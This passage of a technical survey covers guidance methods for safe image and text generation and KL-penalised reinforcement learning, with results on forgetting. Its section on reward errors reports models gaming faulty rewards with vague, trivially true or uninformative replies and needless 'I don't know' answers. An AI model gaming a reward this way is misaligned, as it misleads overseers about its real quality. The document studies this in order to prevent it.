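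*SPREG* (2026) keeps the entropy signal and also tracks which part of the reasoning the model is writing, so it can intervene less in stable conclusions. For safety, *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) replaces entropy with a risk signal. A small safety-trained expert guides the base model only after the signal indicates sustained risk. Otherwise, the base model's probabilities are unchanged.

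### Guidance for images

At each denoising step, a diffusion model estimates the noise $\epsilon(x_t)$ in the current image $x_t$. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, add a classifier that estimates the probability $p(c \mid x_t)$ that the image belongs to class $c$. Classifier guidance shifts the noise estimate in the direction that raises this probability:

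$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t) - w\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{x_t} \ln p(c \mid x_t)$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the noise level and $w$ the strength. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, remove the need for a separate classifier by training the diffusion model both with and without the condition. By Bayes' rule, $p(c \mid x_t)$ is proportional to $p(x_t \mid c)/p(x_t)$, so the gradient comes from the difference between two noise estimates:

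$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t) + w\,\big(\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t)\big)$$

At $w = 1$, this is the ordinary model with a prompt. A higher $w$ pushes the image further towards the prompt, just as a higher $\alpha$ pushes text towards the expert. Both papers describe guidance as improving quality but reducing variety.

Nearly all large image generators rely on such guidance, so a safety method should be judged against a base model that includes it. An image closer to what the unguided model would produce isn't necessarily better. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) finds that guidance at ordinary strengths improves the finished images, even though it makes the network's estimate of the clean image less accurate.

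Guidance with a negative prompt $c_-$ steers the image away from a concept by subtracting $\lambda\,\big(\epsilon(x_t, c_-) - \epsilon(x_t)\big)$ from the noise estimate. This difference is rarely zero, even when the image doesn't contain the concept, so a fixed $\lambda$ alters benign images too.

The ideal correction does fade away on benign images. Suppose the training images divide into safe and unsafe ones, and let $u$ be the probability that the noisy image $x_t$ came from an unsafe one. The best estimate of the clean image, $D$, is a weighted average of the estimates for the two groups, $D = (1-u)D_{\text{safe}} + u D_{\text{unsafe}}$. Rearranging gives

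$$D_{\text{safe}} = D + \frac{u}{1-u}\,(D - D_{\text{unsafe}})$$

When $u$ is zero, the correction is zero. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a similar result, in which the correction is stronger when the current state is more unsafe. Like $V$ for text, $u$ is hard to estimate.

### Guidance at some noise levels

In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) apply classifier-free guidance only in the middle of denoising. Guidance at high noise levels, early in denoising, pushed images for the same prompt towards a handful of templates, while guidance at low noise levels made little difference. In a one-dimensional example with a perfect denoiser, constant guidance almost eliminated one of two groups of valid samples, and switching it off at high noise restored that group.

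The experiments measured quality with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. On 512 × 512 ImageNet images, the largest model's FID fell from 1.81 to 1.40 with guidance at only 6 of 32 steps. A smaller model's FID fell from 2.23 to 1.68. Most of the gain on a related measure came from greater variety.

This schedule depends on the noise level, so it treats every prompt the same. It reduces the distortion in each image but still alters images that needed no guidance. Among later schedules, *Guidance as Variance Matching* calculates a strength for each noise level without tuning, and *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models* (2026) trains the strengths directly. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) lets the strength depend on the state of the individual image, which is necessary to protect benign images.

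### Guiding away from unsafe images

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, add a third noise estimate to classifier-free guidance, based on a text $S$ that lists unwanted content such as violence and nudity:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t) + w\,\big(\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t) - \mu\,(\epsilon(x_t, S) - \epsilon(x_t))\big)$$

The factor $\mu$ has a separate value for each number in the noise estimate. It is zero wherever $\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, S)$ is at or above a threshold, which is meant to limit the correction to the parts that drift towards the unwanted content. The correction can also start after a warm-up, which preserves the overall composition.

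The researchers tested four guidance strengths on Stable Diffusion. They counted inappropriate images generated from 4,703 prompts likely to produce them, and measured FID on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Inappropriate images | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety guidance | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 19% | 16.90 |
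| Strong | 7 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 9% | 18.76 |

The remaining 9% is about the same as the classifiers' false-positive rate, so the strongest setting may have removed nearly all unsafe content. But FID on ordinary captions worsened with each increase in strength, so the method also changed images that needed no correction. One likely reason is that individual values in two noise estimates can fall on the wrong side of the threshold for reasons unrelated to safety.

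Schramowski and colleagues conclude from a user study that the method doesn't reduce quality. At each strength, 62% to 64% of users judged the guided image at least as good as the original. These figures include ties, so they don't show whether more users preferred the guided images or the originals.

*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) comes closer to the ideal correction. It estimates the probability that the unwanted concept is present, updates the estimate at every step, and reduces the guidance strength as the probability falls. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, point out that the odds $u/(1-u)$ are very sensitive when the estimate $u$ is near 1. An estimate of 0.98 gives a weight of 49, and one of 0.99 gives 99. Open-ended prompts are also a problem, because "everything except nudity" isn't a well-defined class and the estimate often stays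 at a moderate level too vague to act on.

Choi and colleagues instead compute a score for the presence of the concept, using the model's own noise estimates so far and its current guess at the finished image. If the score is at or below a threshold $\tau$, the noise estimate passes unchanged. Otherwise they make the smallest correction that brings the score down to $\tau$:

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon(x_t, c) - \frac{\text{score} - \tau}{k\,\|\Delta\|^2}\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \epsilon(x_t, c_-) - \epsilon(x_t)$$

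where $k$ sets how much the guess at the finished image counts. This is the robot's safety filter again, with a noise estimate as the command. If the score never exceeds the threshold, the image is identical to the base model's for the same seed. In practice, the researchers multiply the correction by a factor above 1 to make it more robust, so a corrected image moves further than necessary, but this doesn't affect images that pass. They report fewer successful attacks with benign quality preserved.

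Benign images that share features with unsafe ones are probably the hardest to leave untouched. A medical illustration, for instance, may contain both blood and nudity. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) describes guidance as less reliable when harmful and harmless meanings are entangled. Guidance may then leave unsafe content in place, or suppress so much that it degrades benign images.

Some language models also work by diffusion, filling in or revising many tokens over a series of denoising steps. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) compares full and selective safety guidance on such models, using 600 benign prompts. In all four combinations of model and dataset, selective guidance produced more fluent text than full guidance, and the text was closer in meaning to the reference continuations. Using full guidance for the first eight steps and selective guidance for the next eight preserved meaning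 less well than using selective guidance throughout. Selective guidance still scored lower than the unmodified model on similarity in meaning, so it changed some text that needed no correction.

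## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning can change a model's outputs even on inputs that never appear in training. Developers usually guard against this with the KL penalty described earlier. However, the penalty directly limits changes only on the inputs used to compute it, which are normally the prompts for the new task.

### One training step

In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), each step begins with a batch of prompts. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to each prompt, for example eight, and a program gives each answer a reward $r_i$. It then compares that reward with the rest of the group:

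$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This number is the answer's advantage. If six of eight answers pass a pass/fail test, each passing answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each failing one −1.73. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the passing answers more likely and those of the failing answers less likely.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, write the full objective for a prompt as

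$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, B)$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the answer. Clipping removes any further gain once $\rho_{i,t}$ has moved more than $\epsilon$ from 1 in the rewarded direction, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the model.

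To estimate the KL term, the program runs the base model on the same answers. If a token has probability $p$ under the trained model and $q$ under the base model, it contributes

$$\frac{q}{p} - \ln\frac{q}{p} - 1$$

This is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise, and over many tokens generated by the trained model it averages to the KL divergence. A token whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6 contributes 0.016.

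As before, $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence from the base model, and perfect optimisation would give roughly the tilted distribution. Dymetman points out that at $\beta = 0$ the objective does not depend on the base model. GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group, so the same $\beta$ restrains the model less on prompts whose rewards vary little.

### When every answer earns the same reward

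If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so programs set every advantage to zero by convention. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the objective then has no gradient, which leaves only the KL penalty, if the developer uses one.

With a pass/fail reward, this method works well for benign prompts. If the model always answers a prompt acceptably, the reward doesn't push it away from the base model, and the KL penalty pulls back any answers that have drifted. If the model passes 99.9% of the time, all the answers will pass in 99.2% of groups of eight. At a 90% pass rate, only 43% of groups have no failures, and the other groups push the model away from its failures.

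Graded rewards rarely tie, and the rescaling magnifies small differences. If half the answers score 0.90 and half score 0.92, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half had failed and half had passed. A trivial difference between two acceptable answers can therefore change the model as much as the difference between a wrong answer and a right one.

### Drift through shared weights

The model's outputs on a prompt can change even when that prompt contributes no gradient, because all prompts share the same weights. Suppose training on one prompt, whose final activation is $h_1$, raises a token's score by adding $\eta h_1$ to that token's row of $W_U$. On another prompt, with final activation $h_2$, the same token's score changes by $\eta\, h_1 \cdot h_2$, which is zero only if $h_1$ and $h_2$ are orthogonal. Changes to the lower layers also affect outputs on other prompts, but less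 predictably.

In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads both images and text. They called a prompt mastered once every answer in its group was correct. In 269 of 1,275 later checks of mastered prompts (21%), the group contained both right and wrong answers.

Some of these lapses must be chance. A prompt with a true success rate of 95% yields eight correct answers out of eight 66% of the time, and the next group may include a wrong answer even if the model hasn't changed. Chance is a harder explanation to support for a second experiment, in which the researchers started from the same checkpoint and returned to a set of mastered prompts either at once or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The model still answered a larger share of the prompts perfectly with immediate review than with delayed review,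 and the gap grew with the delay.

On every fifth step, ReMind replaces a tenth of the batch with prompts the model had already mastered. If the model now gets some answers wrong, the advantages are no longer zero and training can correct the mistakes. These review prompts made up about 2% of training prompts and raised average accuracy on eight image benchmarks from 60.3% with plain GRPO to 64.1%. The method restores correct answers, but not necessarily the base model's wording or its mixture of answers. It also reviews only prompts in the training set.

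### Penalising change on the wrong prompts

The KL penalty measures divergence only on the training prompts, which don't include most benign inputs. A developer who trains a model to stop helping with fraud will use prompts about fraud, so the model's answers about cooking or translation could change a great deal without increasing the penalty.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, analyse this problem for a model that learns several tasks in turn. Let $M_{\text{old}}$ be the model after an earlier task, $M$ the model after further training, and $J_{\text{old}}$ the average reward on the earlier task. They prove that

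$$\big|J_{\text{old}}(M_{\text{old}}) - J_{\text{old}}(M)\big| \;\le\; R\,\sqrt{\frac{N}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{old}}}$$

$R$ is the largest possible difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, and $N$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. $\bar D_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL divergence per token, with $M_{\text{old}}$ as the first argument, measured on $M_{\text{old}}$'s answers to prompts from the earlier task.

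The proof has three steps. The average reward can't change by more than $R$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of answers. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between whole answers. By the chain rule, that divergence equals $N$ times the average divergence per token.

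With a pass/fail reward, a total divergence of 0.02 nats per answer limits the drop in pass rate to 10 percentage points. At 0.5 nats, the limit is 50 points. Above 2 nats, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 100 points, the most a pass rate can fall. Actual drops may be much smaller.

The same proof applies to any set of benign prompts, and Pinsker's inequality holds whichever model comes first in the KL divergence. The usual penalty therefore differs from what the proof requires mainly in the prompts it uses. GRPO computes its penalty on prompts from the current task, and Luo and colleagues argue that this can substitute for measuring divergence on earlier tasks only when the current and earlier prompts are similar enough. *RL's Razor* (2025), by contrast, reports that divergence on the new task reliably predicts forgetting.

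### Five tasks in a row

To test this, Luo and colleagues built a benchmark from five image-and-text tasks released in 2025, so the models were less likely to have seen them. They trained Qwen3-VL models on medical questions, finding the shortest route, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts, in that order. They measured accuracy on each task immediately after training on it and again at the end of the sequence. In the table, GSPO is a later variant of GRPO without the KL penalty, and CPO is the researchers' own method.

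| Average accuracy | 2B model, after each task | 2B model, at the end | 4B model, after each task | 4B model, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.5% | 35.3% | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 55.9% | 44.3% | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with $\beta = 0.04$ | 48.8% | 42.3% | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 64.7% | 49.9% | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 65.3% | 53.8% | 69.7% | 67.3% |

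Luo and colleagues conclude that GRPO's penalty reduces learning and fails to mitigate forgetting. The smaller model's results fit this conclusion best. The penalty reduced its learning by 7 points and its final accuracy by 2 points. On route-finding, the model reached 54.8% without the penalty. With it, the model reached only 25.9% and then fell to 4.4%.

On the 4B model, the penalty reduced learning by less than a point and raised final accuracy by almost 4 points. It also reduced average forgetting from 10.9 points to 6.5, which is still substantial. The penalty therefore gave some protection on this model, but not reliably across the two models tested. The researchers did not test it on the 8B model.

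On eleven general benchmarks, which are closer to benign inputs, GRPO without a penalty lowered the 4B model's average score from 59.5% to 53.1%. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images, the score fell from 51.2% to 39.7%.

### Adding benign prompts to the penalty

The most direct remedy is to compute the reward on the prompts that need correction and the penalty on a sample of benign ones:

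$$\max_M \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{prompts to correct}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim M}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{benign prompts}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(B(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,M(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

This penalises the quantity in Luo and colleagues' bound. The developer doesn't need correct answers to the benign prompts, because the target is the base model's probabilities.

Much of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a chip-design language. They had no access to Llama's original training data, so they gave the model only the marker that opens a document and let it write. It produced text resembling that data, such as the start of a medical paper or a Python program. A KL penalty on this text almost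 eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, and a penalty on another model's public training data worked equally well.

Ordinary training on that public data, without the KL penalty, caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this training teaches the model a new distribution of text, whereas the penalty only penalizes changes in its predictions. They also found that, even with the penalty, small models that had already absorbed about as much text as they could hold had to lose some of it to learn new material.

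In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), Riemer, Miehling and colleagues combined ordinary training on web text with a KL penalty on the new task's data. They fine-tuned four Qwen 2.5 models with LoRA on tasks such as simplifying text and writing headlines, using 1,000 examples per task. They measured forgetting as the average drop, in points, on six general benchmarks, and learning as the gain in similarity to the reference answers for the new task.

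| Web texts per training example | $\beta$ | Forgetting | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

With replay, $\beta = 0.01$ removed forgetting on average but reduced learning by two-fifths. At $\beta = 0.001$, the models learned as much as with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot less than a fifth as much.

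The third row is some evidence against the claim that a penalty on new-task data can't protect anything else. Without replay, setting $\beta = 0.01$ cut forgetting from 15.4 points to 1.2. Shared weights may again be the reason, since keeping answers stable on some prompts also limits changes to weights that other prompts use.

That indirect protection isn't dependable. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on worked solutions to financial questions, with a KL penalty on the same solutions. The base model averaged 78.0% on five general benchmarks. Its average fell to 23.6% after fine-tuning without a penalty, and to 23.2%, 21.3% and 10.6% with $\beta$ at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The two studies used different models, data and methods of updating the weights, so it's unclear why their results disagree.

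The text used to compute the penalty matters, as do the prompts. GRPO computes it on answers from the model being trained. If that model has almost stopped producing some older kind of answer, a batch may contain no examples of it, and the update then ignores it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that mixing in stored examples fixes this without changing the objective, provided they are reweighted.

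### Leaving wrong answers out of the penalty

On a prompt that needs correction, the ordinary KL penalty works against the correction itself. Part of the divergence comes from the change in the success rate, and another part from changes among the wrong answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes both parts. Its method, CoKL, penalises only

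$$D_{\text{KL}}(B_+ \,\|\, M_+)$$

where $B_+$ and $M_+$ are the two models' distributions over correct answers. If the reward and penalty use the same prompts, the best possible result for any positive $\beta$ is the base model conditioned on correctness, which the ordinary penalty never quite reaches. In the paper's experiments, CoKL gave a better balance of learning and retention than existing penalties.

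In practice, CoKL computes its penalty on a separate set of prompts that the base model can answer correctly. The formula doesn't penalise a model for answering those prompts correctly less often, as long as its correct answers keep their relative odds. The version used in training partly fixes this by raising the probability of the base model's correct answers when none of the trained model's sampled answers is correct. For benign prompts, the ordinary penalty looks safer because the success rate doesn't need to improve, and any drop in that rate adds to the divergence.

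### Protecting weights instead of prompts

Luo and colleagues' method, CPO, needs no stored prompts. For small changes to the weights, the divergence on an earlier task is approximately

$$\bar D_{\text{old}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k)^2$$

where $\tilde\theta_k$ is a weight after the earlier task, $\theta_k$ is its current value and $F_k$ measures how sensitive the outputs are to it. (This version ignores interactions between weights.) Calculating $F_k$ would require prompts from the earlier task. CPO instead uses the distance each weight moved while the model was learning that task, on the theory that training moves sensitive weights further.

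After each task, CPO adds the weights that changed most to a protected set, taking the top 2.5% in each weight matrix for the 4B and 8B models and 10% for the 2B model. During later training, it adds a penalty proportional to the absolute change in these weights. On the 4B model, final accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 56.2% when the same number of weights was protected at random. Penalising the squared change gave only 57.4%, because it allowed many small changes that added up.

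CPO preserved average scores on the general benchmarks, but scores for individual abilities still changed a lot. The 2B model averaged 50.1% before training and 50.0% after, but its counting score fell from 83.3% to 65.4% and its score on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, rose from 48.0% to 60.5%.

The protected set is also empty during the first task, so CPO does nothing for a developer who wants to make a single correction to a finished model. Chavan and colleagues' Subspace Tuning applies from the start. It splits each weight matrix into directions, ranks them by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, and blocks changes to the top 99%. Across four fine-tuning subjects, Qwen3-8B's average on general benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 79.6% with this restriction and to 37.6% without it. Accuracy on the new tasks was almost the same either way. The experiments used supervised training,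 so they don't establish how well the restriction would work with GRPO.

### Exploiting errors in the reward

A KL penalty can also fail when the reward is wrong. Suppose an output has a base probability of one in a million and a faulty scoring program gives it a reward of 1,000, while everything else scores about 0. Moving 1% of the probability to that output raises the average reward by 10 but adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence. The penalty coefficient would have to be very large to outweigh that gain.

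Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty makes the best model more useful. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, so this failure may be uncommon at present.

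Capping the reward removes the extreme errors. With a maximum of 1, the same shift would increase the reward by at most 0.01, which exceeds the penalty for 0.08 nats only if $\beta$ is below about 0.12. If the developer sets the cap at the score where an output becomes acceptable, all acceptable outputs get the same reward. In the earlier four-output example, capping the grades at 0.5 would leave the odds between the two acceptable outputs at 1.7. A pass/fail reward also treats all acceptable outputs equally, but it gives no partial credit to unacceptable ones.

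Chen and colleagues compared pass/fail and graded rewards while training Qwen3-8B to make fewer false statements. Their pass/fail reward is 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the answer and web documents, and 0 otherwise. The graded reward, VeriScore, is the share of individually checked claims that the documents support.

| | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general benchmarks |
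|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Graded reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Pass/fail reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The graded reward encouraged answers made up of vague, trivially true statements or accurate facts that had little to do with the question. The pass/fail reward corrected more and reduced judged quality less. The researchers stopped training if the score on any of the ten benchmarks fell by more than 10%, so these scores are not an entirely independent test.

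The pass/fail reward still changed many answers. The average number of factual claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, although the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). Conditioning on a fully correct answer would itself favour short answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with three claims passes 73% of the time and one with ten passes 35%. The model also learned to reply "I don't know" to 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, including some it had previously answered correctly.

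Models can exploit pass/fail rewards too. In one comparison, the model earned reward with very short, uninformative replies at $\beta = 0.001$, and raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. Even as a pass/fail test with a threshold of 0.5, VeriScore still depended on writing style, so training continued to favour some styles and the quality of the answers fell.

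## Whether smaller drift means less forgetting

KL penalties and protected weights both assume that a model keeps more of its old abilities if further training moves it less. *RL's Razor* turns this assumption into a precise claim, that the amount of forgetting depends on

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(B(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,M(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

If the divergence between the base model $B$ and the trained model $M$ on prompts from the new task predicts forgetting, a developer can estimate it without testing any old tasks. That would be surprising, because Luo and colleagues' bound requires the divergence on prompts from the old tasks.

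### Comparing methods at equal skill

A fair comparison of forgetting has to hold success on the new task constant, because a model could avoid forgetting by learning nothing. The researchers trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. They trained some copies by supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, which for mathematics and chemistry came from stronger models, and others by GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. For each method, they kept the copies with the best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and average score on six older benchmarks.

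At the same new-task accuracy, reinforcement learning left scores on older tasks nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning lowered them substantially. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even small gains from fine-tuning came with a sharp loss elsewhere. Reinforcement learning also changed the model less on text unrelated to any of the tasks. The researchers compared how each trained model's activations and the base model's arranged random Wikipedia paragraphs relative to one another. On a scale where 1 means no change from the base model, reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and fine-tuning 0.56.

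These experiments don't show that drift causes forgetting, because the two methods differ in several other ways. For example, fine-tuning uses answers from another source and gives the model no wrong answers to learn from.

### One curve for five methods

To test the claim with many more training runs, the researchers built a small substitute. A three-layer network receives a picture of a handwritten digit and outputs a label, which counts as correct if it is even for an even digit or odd for an odd one. For a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, much as a chat prompt has many acceptable replies. The researchers first trained the network on 500 digits and 500 pictures of clothing. They then trained it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

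The experiment compared five methods: GRPO with and without a KL penalty, and fine-tuning on three sets of labels. Using 15 learning rates and saving checkpoints during training gave about 500 results per method. When forgetting was plotted against KL divergence, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning followed the same curve, and a quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%, and changes in activations explained 52% to 55%. Putting the trained model first in the KL divergence gave 93%, so the order mattered little here.

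For the language models, the same kind of fit explained 71%. Part of any such correlation arises because longer or faster training raises both divergence and forgetting. COAST's correlation between collateral cost and accuracy has the same weakness. But training length and speed alone don't explain why different methods share a curve. If divergence only reflected how hard the network was trained, each method could easily have had its own curve.

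### Labels chosen to minimise drift

The three sets of fine-tuning labels provide a more direct test. Suppose the base network gives each even label a probability of 18% and each odd label 2% when it sees a 4. All three of these distributions would make it answer correctly every time:

| Labels for an even digit | Probability of each label used | KL divergence from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 100% | 1.71 |
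| 0 or 4 | 50% | 1.02 |
| Any even label, in the base network's proportions | 20% | 0.11 |

The last row is the base network conditioned on a correct answer, which *RL's Razor* calls the oracle distribution. (The table puts the trained network first, because the other order would give infinity in every row.)

Fine-tuning on labels drawn from the oracle distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned one network on the outputs of another trained by reinforcement learning, and the first matched the second on both tasks. In this small network, forgetting therefore depends on the distribution that training reaches. Reinforcement learning causes little forgetting because it ends up close to the base network, and fine-tuning causes even less when its labels are closer to the base network.

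*RL's Razor* also proves, under two assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward converges to the nearest distribution that always succeeds. The proof assumes that each training round fits the reweighted distribution almost completely, and that the set of distributions the model can represent has a structure that neural networks generally lack. Ordinary training takes small gradient steps, which can instead collapse the model onto a single correct answer, according to the analysis in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*.

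### Learning from the model's own answers

Training is on-policy if the model learns from answers it has just written. *RL's Razor* attributes the small drift of reinforcement learning to on-policy training. On the chemistry questions, models trained with GRPO or with a simpler on-policy method that ignores wrong answers drifted less and forgot less than models trained with two methods that used answers from elsewhere. One of those two methods also learned from wrong answers, but this didn't help.

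*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to answer MMLU questions by fine-tuning, it gained 11.1 points on that test and lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks. With GRPO it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's group comparison, generally learned less but still forgot far less than fine-tuned models.

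One of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the oracle test. They sampled five answers to each training prompt from the base model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on them. Those answers come from the base model's distribution conditioned on correctness, which caused the least forgetting in the digit network. Yet after training on MMLU this way, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost 34.6 points on other tasks. Its divergence from the base model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. Two passes over a fixed sample evidently took the model far from the distribution that produced the sample, so training toward a distribution close to the base model doesn't guarantee that the trained model stays close to it.

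When Chen and colleagues had two Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, fine-tuning on those answers caused little or no forgetting and matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on the new task. Fine-tuning on answers saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. A developer may therefore get most of the benefit without generating new answers at every step.

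### Old and new behaviour as two peaks

Chen and colleagues explain the result with a simulation in which a model's outputs form two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. Fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(target ‖ model), and reinforcement learning minimises the reverse, KL(model ‖ target). Both measure distance from the training target, whereas drift measures distance from the base model. When the new curve had reached 90% of the intended gain, training with forward KL had reduced the model's overlap with the old behaviour by 0.12, while training with reverse KL had left the old curve largely intact.

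The result depends on the starting point. A model with only one curve to move lost slightly more of its old behaviour under reverse KL, 0.70 against 0.64. With two curves, the model also began to forget under reverse KL when the new target was far from where it started.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* proves several results about this two-peak model. Let $\beta$ be the share of probability on the old peak, and suppose that the peaks don't overlap and both already have the right shape. Fine-tuning on new examples alone then minimises

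$$\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

This is 1.39 when three-quarters of the probability is on the old peak and zero when none is, so training removes the old behaviour entirely. Reinforcement learning instead aims at a mixture with a share $\alpha$ of old behaviour, and minimises

$$\beta\ln\frac{\beta}{\alpha} + (1-\beta)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

which is lowest at $\beta = \alpha$. If the peaks overlap, reinforcement learning can also shift the old one, but the bound on this effect shrinks rapidly with distance. It depends on an overlap measure that, for two bell curves of equal width, equals $e^{-\delta^2/8}$ when their centres are $\delta$ standard deviations apart. That is 0.61 at a distance of 2 and 0.01 at a distance of 6.

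This comparison changes the target as well as the order of the KL divergence. Reverse KL towards new data alone would be infinite for any $\beta$ above zero, so minimising it would also eliminate the old behaviour. The paper also shows that fine-tuning keeps a share $\lambda$ of the old behaviour if a share $\lambda$ of the training examples is old. With either order of the divergence, the old peak survives when the target includes it.

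The two peaks are also alternative answers to the same prompt. In a language model, old and new tasks mostly have different prompts, and a target for the new prompts doesn't specify how the model should answer the old ones.

### Similar divergence, different forgetting

Chen and colleagues also checked whether divergence predicted forgetting in their own experiments. The overall correlation was 0.52, so divergence explained about 27% of the variation in forgetting. These results are for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

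| Training task | Method | Divergence from base | Average points lost on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Fine-tuning, another model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| IFEval | Fine-tuning, own answers | 52.4 | 6.9 |
| IFEval | GRPO | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| MMLU | Fine-tuning, another model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| MMLU | Fine-tuning, own answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Countdown | Fine-tuning, another model's answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
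| Countdown | Fine-tuning, own answers | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| Countdown | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

Within each task, GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. The two kinds of fine-tuning are harder to rank. Across six comparisons between them, which include a Qwen model tested the same way, the one with the larger divergence forgot less in four.

Divergences measured on different tasks are not comparable either. GRPO moved the model further on Countdown (70.6) than fine-tuning did on IFEval (61.1), but the GRPO model lost nothing and the fine-tuned model lost 26.2 points. A safe limit chosen from one dataset could be badly wrong on another.

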